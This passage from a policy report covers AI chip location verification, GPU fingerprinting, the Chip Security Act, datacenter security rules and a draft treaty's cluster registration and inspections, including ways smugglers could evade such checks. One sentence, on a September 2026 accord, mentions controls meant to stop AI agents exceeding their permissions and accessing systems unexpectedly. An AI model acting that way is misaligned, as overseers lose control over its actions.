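Smugglers can also disconnect a chip. Regulators would then have to treat a chip that stops responding as a warning sign, although honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break down or sit in storage. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, and flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days.

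### Recognising a GPU without a key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences, which an owner can't copy to another machine as easily as a cryptographic key. In the test, many small processors inside the GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it reached. The order in which they finish varies between GPUs.

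The manufacturer would record these fingerprints before selling the chip. If each chip had only one fingerprint, a smuggler could save it and send it again later. The test therefore starts from a random number, the seed, which changes which parts of each processor take part and how long they wait. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the manufacturer has to record results for many seeds.

Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, but with so few GPUs the true rate could be as low as 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 mistakes among a million chips. Tee and Happel have yet to establish whether the fingerprints change with age, transport or temperature, and whether a smuggler could simulate a GPU well enough to fake its fingerprint.

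The test also takes about 2.9 seconds to run, which is slow for measuring distance. A computer in Singapore could pass the seed to a GPU in Shanghai and send back the answer, adding about 38 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 1.3% of the running time. A smuggler could hide that delay by making the GPU run slightly faster. Tee and Happel recognise this danger in general terms and suggest developing many different tests, so that a smuggler can't prepare for all of them. Without a faster test, fingerprinting looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for replacing the key in a ping. It also can't identify chips already sold unless someone records their fingerprints now.

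### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

The fullest assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published in September by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSET asked whether each method is:

- **verifiable**, so that a regulator can check the result;
- **accurate** enough to show whether a chip is where it should be;
- **secure** against owners who cheat;
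- **repeatable**, so that regulators can use it again and again.

Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. CSET rejected video inspections, sending chips in by post, inventory software and other electronic ways of locating a chip because they were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

IAPS had explained the trade-off between electronic methods two years earlier:

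| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which may not reach indoors anyway |
| Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 metres | The chip needs an antenna, and the signals are not secure |
| Pings | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | The result is imprecise and requires many landmark servers |

GPS is more precise than export controls need, while a ping's lower precision is acceptable if the forbidden country is far away.

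CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of pings and inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, according to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report. The result is strong because it covers so many assumptions, but a simulation can't establish how many smugglers would learn to fake a reply. CSET still wants inspections to follow failed pings, because investigators have to visit a datacenter to find out what happened to a chip.

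CSET describes the cost of tracking as "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than IAPS did in 2024. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 33 chips at $30,000 each. The two may be counting different costs, since investigating the results costs more than sending pings. If a regulator tracked a million chips and 1% failed to respond in a given month, it would have 10,000 cases to investigate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would receive these leads, as extremely short of resources.

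CSET expects tracking to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET also believes the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. It advises the bureau to let companies choose among acceptable methods for a trial period, then decide whether to require a particular one. An independent organisation approved by the bureau would run the landmark servers, so that chipmakers don't have to police their own customers.

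### Registries and operating licences

A ping shows roughly where a chip is, but a regulator also needs to know where it should be. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, buyer and approved location. Phone networks already do something similar when they check a handset's identity number against a list of stolen phones.

Keeping a registry up to date would be difficult because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CSET would therefore make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, however often it changes hands. The registry could also help investigators find smugglers. If 500 missing chips had all passed through one reseller, investigators could start there. But the registry would have to be well protected, because thieves could use it to find the most valuable chips.

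An operating licence would go further than a registry, because the chip would stop working without one. Under offline licensing, the owner receives a digitally signed file that allows one chip to run for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts down the time or operations remaining. The owner can bring the next licence in on a disk, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. In 2025, rebuilding.tech, a website of policy proposals, recommended offline licences and location checks as conditions for exporting chips.

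A smuggled chip would lose its value when its licence ran out, but a long licence would allow substantial use before then. With 90 days left on their licences, 10,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Licences would also not stop an intruder who hijacks a licensed server, because its chips would work regardless of who was using them.

The main dispute is over who should be able to disable chips that someone else owns. A foreign government might not want its datacenters to depend on licences from Washington. Errors are another concern. If the system wrongly refused to renew 0.1% of licences, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose ten, and losing even one server can stop a large training run. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends that regulators thoroughly test location checks before a failed check can slow down or disable a chip. IAPS suggests a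 milder penalty, which would slow data exchange between a suspicious chip and other chips until the owner explains. This would make large training runs much harder while leaving smaller jobs largely unaffected.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence before connecting, according to Infobae. He also sponsors the Chip Security Act, a less strict bill that is much closer to becoming law.

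### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version in June for the House's annual defence bill. It lists four options:

- regular inspections or stock checks at the approved site;
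- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-owned company that keeps secure control of them or another organisation the government trusts;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

The department could require different methods for different regions or companies. It would have to meet these deadlines:

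| Time after the bill becomes law | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The department reports to Congress on the methods it plans to use |
| 270 days | It publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | It issues the final rules and starts requiring a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | It reports on whether the mechanisms need strengthening |

After that review, the department would have up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms, if it chose to. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement.

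Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these delays and the bill's wording on inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but an owner who knows the date can hide evidence beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections sometimes are. Rehman also objects that the bill allows the department to keep a registry of chips but doesn't require it to.

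Huizenga's June text also weakens a reporting requirement. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the final rules must require companies to tell the bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. Under the June text, the rules "may" include this requirement. Without it, the exporter and its customer could be the only ones who know about a failed ping.

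The bill would also leave out many chips. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not help find chips that smugglers have already taken to China. It excludes chips not designed or marketed for datacenters, so it would probably not cover the 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards that Lava found at Chinese addresses, even though these cards have faced export restrictions since 2023. The bill does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips, so the first location checks would probably rely on security features already in the hardware.

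The bill has come much closer to passing in recent months. Greenberg Traurig report that the House committee approved it in March with overwhelming support and that the Senate added a version to its own defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that leading politicians from both parties called for the measure to stay in the final defence bill.

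On 4 December 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for including the bill in the defence package had given it the day before. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the bill had changed very little, but congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, so the exact deadlines and options could still differ from Huizenga's version. Congress also has to pass the whole package. It has passed one every year for half a century, though Defense Daily called support for this one "tenuous" in an early December headline.

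### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement on 30 November, a few days before Huang testified to the Senate. Some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that identifies their chips and shows where they are during Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

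Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025. The new requirement should increase that number, but it applies to cloud companies, not every buyer, so a shell company that claims to use the chips for its own business might avoid it. Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers could face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

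The arrangement also relies on Nvidia to check customers whose orders it wants to keep. CSET proposed an independent operator to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that its requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said the opposite in private. According to Infobae, he recalled their answer as roughly "yes, of course we can do it", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

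Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked its own AI chips across its datacenters. This shows that tracking works on a large scale, but not that it can withstand cheating, because Google has less reason to deceive its own tracking system than a smuggler has to deceive a regulator. Nvidia's new requirement also weakens the argument that the basic technology doesn't exist.

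The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than checks built into tamper-proof hardware. It still considers pings a cheap deterrent, especially for large datacenters, where smugglers would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Extracting one chip's key may be worthwhile as an experiment, but repeating a delicate physical attack 10,000 times would be slow and might destroy some chips. This argument depends on each chip having its own key, and would fail if a smuggler found a flaw that exposed many keys at once.

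Tech Policy Press objects that a chip's location reveals little about who benefits from it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a Chinese customer who rents it remotely. A location check would give the same result in both cases, so lawmakers have put measures on remote access into a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

### Back doors and privacy

Nvidia has also campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system. Criminals or spies might find one built into a chip for regulators.

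CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. Huizenga's text is a little narrower than that. It says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a feature that disables chips outside a certain area, or anything that seriously weakens a chip's security. The bill therefore doesn't force chipmakers to add these features, but it also doesn't stop them from doing so voluntarily or change the department's other legal powers.

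Such assurances may not convince foreign buyers. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The regulator attributed these claims to unnamed American experts. Even an unproven accusation can give a government a reason to discourage companies from buying the chips.

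Pings threaten privacy less than many of the monitoring methods described earlier. A ping reveals a chip's identity and rough location, but not what it is calculating or for whom. IAPS also argues that pings don't allow secret surveillance, since the owner has to let the chip respond. However, owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers, and every new connection needs protection. Chips at a highly secure site with no outside connections couldn't respond, so the site would need inspections instead.

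Some buyers may still dislike being watched. Marketplace (2025) reported this concern and a warning that making American AI harder to obtain would encourage China to invest more in its own. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the Commerce Department to compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and by letting it waive the tracking requirement if the requirement put American companies at an unfair disadvantage. Before granting a waiver, the department would have to show that untracked foreign chips were available in large numbers and that its other export powers had failed to solve the problem.

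## Security rules and registration for clusters

A location check can show that a chip is in the right building, but not whether the building is secure or what the chip is doing. Existing law includes some security rules, but they mostly protect models from theft. Compulsory registration of clusters, with inspections of what the clusters run, is still largely a proposal.

### Security duties in law

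The broadest binding duty is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The duty doesn't cover cloud companies that only rent out GPUs. A separate EU directive, NIS2, sets general cybersecurity duties for cloud and datacenter companies, but mostly leaves out small ones.

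The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its security chapter promise to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The code exempts any model that is less capable than a model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for weights, since stealing such a model would add little danger, but the GPUs are just as useful to an intruder whatever model they were bought to train.

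California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A lab would probably not breach either law if someone mined cryptocurrency on its idle GPUs, although the logins and access rules that protect weights would also hinder the miner.

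US federal policy relies mainly on cooperation. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) found in September 2025 that governments mostly treated AI datacenters like any others, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not change this for private companies. It orders agencies to strengthen the government's own systems and offers developers a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government before release. It also tells prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which covers some thefts of computing power but places no security duty on the owners of the hardware.

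A voluntary accord of September 2026 more directly addresses AI agents that exceed their permissions. Six companies signed it with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital systems unexpectedly, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The companies have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so the accord does not cover the small operators whose servers intruders take over most often.

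### Withdrawn conditions and unfinished standards

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let approved datacenter companies send large numbers of chips to most countries without a licence for each shipment, provided they met security standards for their buildings, networks and staff. These included FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services. The conditions applied to the datacenter itself and were partly meant to stop barred users from getting the chips, so they covered misuse better than the laws above. But a buyer could order up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year without meeting them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying.

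The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters that could resist attacks by the most capable states. These datacenters were meant for military and intelligence work, so the plan would affect commercial clusters only if their owners sought such contracts or chose to follow the standards.

NIST is writing more general guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular technology. It plans five in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, including one for AI developers and two for AI agents. The name dates from October 2026, after a presidential order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST hoped to publish a first public draft early in the budget year that began in October 2025, but its most recent document is an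 annotated outline from January 2026, which deals with systems that make predictions.

NIST's overlays aim to protect "information and users". That aim doesn't mention computing power, though many of the underlying measures, such as access control, would protect it too. NIST states that nobody is required to use the overlays.

One related overlay is complete. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 security measures to high-performance computing, which includes AI training. They started from NIST's middle level of protection and tried to avoid measures that would slow the machines down. A university with a small cluster could use this overlay today, but doing so is voluntary.

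### Registering every cluster above 16 H100s

The strictest registration proposal is part of a draft treaty to stop companies and states from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits on training:

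| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

To enforce the limits, member states would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a monitored facility. At least every 90 days, they would update the register with the chips' location, type, number and connections. Owners would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

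Scher and colleagues chose 16 because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than hobbyists normally spend, and would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The two-year estimate assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed. At the more cautious rate used earlier, 4×10^14 operations a second per chip, the run would take about five years.

With each new generation of GPUs, fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold. According to the specifications in Rahman's hardware list, eight of the Blackwell GPUs used in Nvidia's GB200 racks are faster than 16 H100s. A university department could therefore have to register a single new server, while a server with eight H100s, the kind of machine that intruders hijack, would remain exempt.

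The United States once planned a much looser reporting rule. The revoked Executive Order 14110 would have required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s, or some 6,300 times the treaty's threshold.

### Splitting a cluster to stay below the threshold

A developer can divide a large cluster into sites of 16 H100s and link them over the internet. By Rahman's estimate, two such sites, with hardware costing $1.6 million, could exceed the treaty's 10^24 limit within two years. This would still be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together on a job as one cluster, wherever they are. But each site would look like a small cluster that needs no registration, and inspectors would have to discover the link between them.

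A threshold based only on speed also lets the developer choose chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s, an older chip, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. Each site can then hold a larger model, which reduces the losses from training across many sites.

Rahman therefore proposed adding a memory threshold, so that a cluster would need registration if it exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The developer could then put only 16 A100s at each site, which together are about as fast as five H100s. Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model a site could hold from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Matching the quality of the original model would take about five times as many sites, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The treaty's current text includes the memory limit.

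The memory limit is less effective against a developer with a good internet connection. The $12.9 million arrangement given earlier for gigabit connections uses 16 H100s at each site. Together these have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the limit would not raise the cost. It would still prevent the developer from using larger models that make better use of the same computing.

### Rahman's countermeasures

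Rahman rated six ways of stopping scattered training by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are informed judgements, not experimental results.

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
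| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends all the measures except limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic. Speed limits would work only if they cut everyone's connection speed far below today's levels, because a developer could place the sites among ordinary homes. Monitoring would reveal little because the data is encrypted. A site would also send less data than the average American connection can carry, and could vary the timing to make its traffic look like something else.

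A chip registry is more promising because training spread across sites needs extra hardware, and the developer has to evade the registry for all of it. Its weakness is that a developer could combine registered chips with older, unrecorded ones.

Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, because more people have to install and repair the machines. Rahman suggests copying the US financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports. But whistleblowers offer the least protection against the cheapest violation, two sites with 16 H100s each, because a few loyal employees could look after the four servers in total. Whistleblowers are also harder to reach in a secret state project, where talking to foreigners may be a crime.

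Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the last major treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each country 18 a year. If a training run is spread across several sites, finding one could expose the others through its records and connections. However, training with newer methods can continue after a site is lost, so inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time.

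### Checking a declared site

At a registered site, inspectors already know where the chips are and have to establish what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe methods that they could combine like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips and compare them with the register.
2. They install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Guards at the exits could also check vehicles, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile factories.
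3. The operator keeps a record of every job, including which chips it used and for how long.
4. Inspectors choose some of the jobs and run parts of them again on other machines. If the results don't match, the record may be false.
5. They add up the chip time that they have not been able to verify. If it is too little for a banned training run, the site passes.

The last step is much harder at large sites. At 4×10^14 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours. That is 96% of a month's capacity at a site with 1,000 H100s, but less than 10% at one with 10,000 and about 1% at one with 100,000. Someone evading the limit could also spread the run over a year, using only 0.8% of the capacity of 10,000 H100s. In the earlier example of GPU-hour accounts, the 720,000 hours of ordinary idle time in a month would already be enough to exceed the limit. Inspectors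 would therefore also need power readings from the idle chips.

Rerunning a random sample of recorded jobs can help inspectors find false records. If 10% of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a fake, checking about 30 would catch at least one with 95% probability. If only 1% were false, inspectors would need to check about 300. The same checks might also expose an intruder's job hidden under a legitimate name, although that isn't their purpose.

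Rerunning a job requires the operator to hand over the job's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a datacenter that both sides trust not to leak them, but admit it would be difficult to build. They also consider limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have an outside connection that is fast enough to send text and too slow to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Under the later treaty's limits, however, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would still have to check the jobs inside them.

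Most of these methods need years of development before they could withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because inspectors who can enter a building often don't need advanced technology. If no method gives enough confidence, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off, which inspectors can easily confirm.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The methods for finding a hidden cluster depend mainly on its size. Scher and colleagues propose this schedule for a government searching its own territory:

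| Size in H100-equivalents | Found by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, interviews |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, visits |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | Visits, payments to owners, undercover operations |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Payments to owners, undercover operations, black-market monitoring |

Satellite images can show a large datacenter's substations and power lines, and thermal cameras can detect its heat. A state might hide a datacenter inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors would also visit places such as aluminium smelters. At the power use given earlier for 20,000 H100s, a site with 10,000 needs more than 12 megawatts. A site with 16 needs about 20 kilowatts, roughly what two or three electric cars draw while charging at home, so it would not stand out in satellite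 images or to an electricity company.

Investigators would have to find small clusters through people and paperwork. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the register, interview the technicians who install cooling equipment, or pose as sellers of unregistered chips. Governments could also pay owners to hand in their chips or house them in a monitored facility.

Financial records can expose larger projects. Rahman estimates that matching the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, would take $441 million of hardware spread across small sites. Splitting the purchases might not hide them, since bank investigators already look for people who divide payments to stay below reporting limits. But a minimal violation would cost $1.6 million, which is an unremarkable sum for a technology company.

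Smuggled chips, which lack reliable sales records, could fill many small sites. Even 100,000 H100s, the low end of the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for China, would fill 6,250 sites with 16 chips each. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret datacenters, partly because spreading training across many sites makes any single building less important. Tracking would work well for new chips, but for those already sold, the proposed two-year search for small clusters would take as long as the minimal training run it is meant to prevent.

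### Cost, surveillance and sovereignty

Registration would be fairly cheap for companies with large datacenters, which could stay where they are. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100s would generally have to move their chips. Scher and colleagues argue that they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity.

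The ban on large training runs would require a far greater sacrifice, because it would end work on more capable general models. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and make exceptions for areas such as medicine. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice. Someone who considers that risk negligible would reject the ban, but might still support a register as a way to find smuggled chips.

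Surveillance is harder to limit, because inspectors would see companies' code and training data, and governments would interview AI researchers. To reduce this risk, the draft requires supervised access to data and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. Continuous inspection of private businesses also has a precedent in the US, where the nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

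But the threshold would have to keep falling as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need fewer than two after two years, and eventually only a home computer. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, including research on training across scattered hardware. This would avoid monitoring ordinary computer owners but limit researchers' freedom to work and publish.

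The treaty would also give a few governments a great deal of power. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, and might be able to disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, possibly as few as one to ten people at a private company. This reply is persuasive only to those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Council decisions would need both countries' agreement, which makes it harder for either to abuse the system but easier for one to block action against itself.

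Other countries would have to let American and Chinese inspectors approve training in their territory. In return they could buy chips, which the coalition would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. Checks at military and intelligence sites could be less intrusive, though Scher and colleagues concede that other members might find this unfair. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with voluntary exchanges of information about the largest datacenters.
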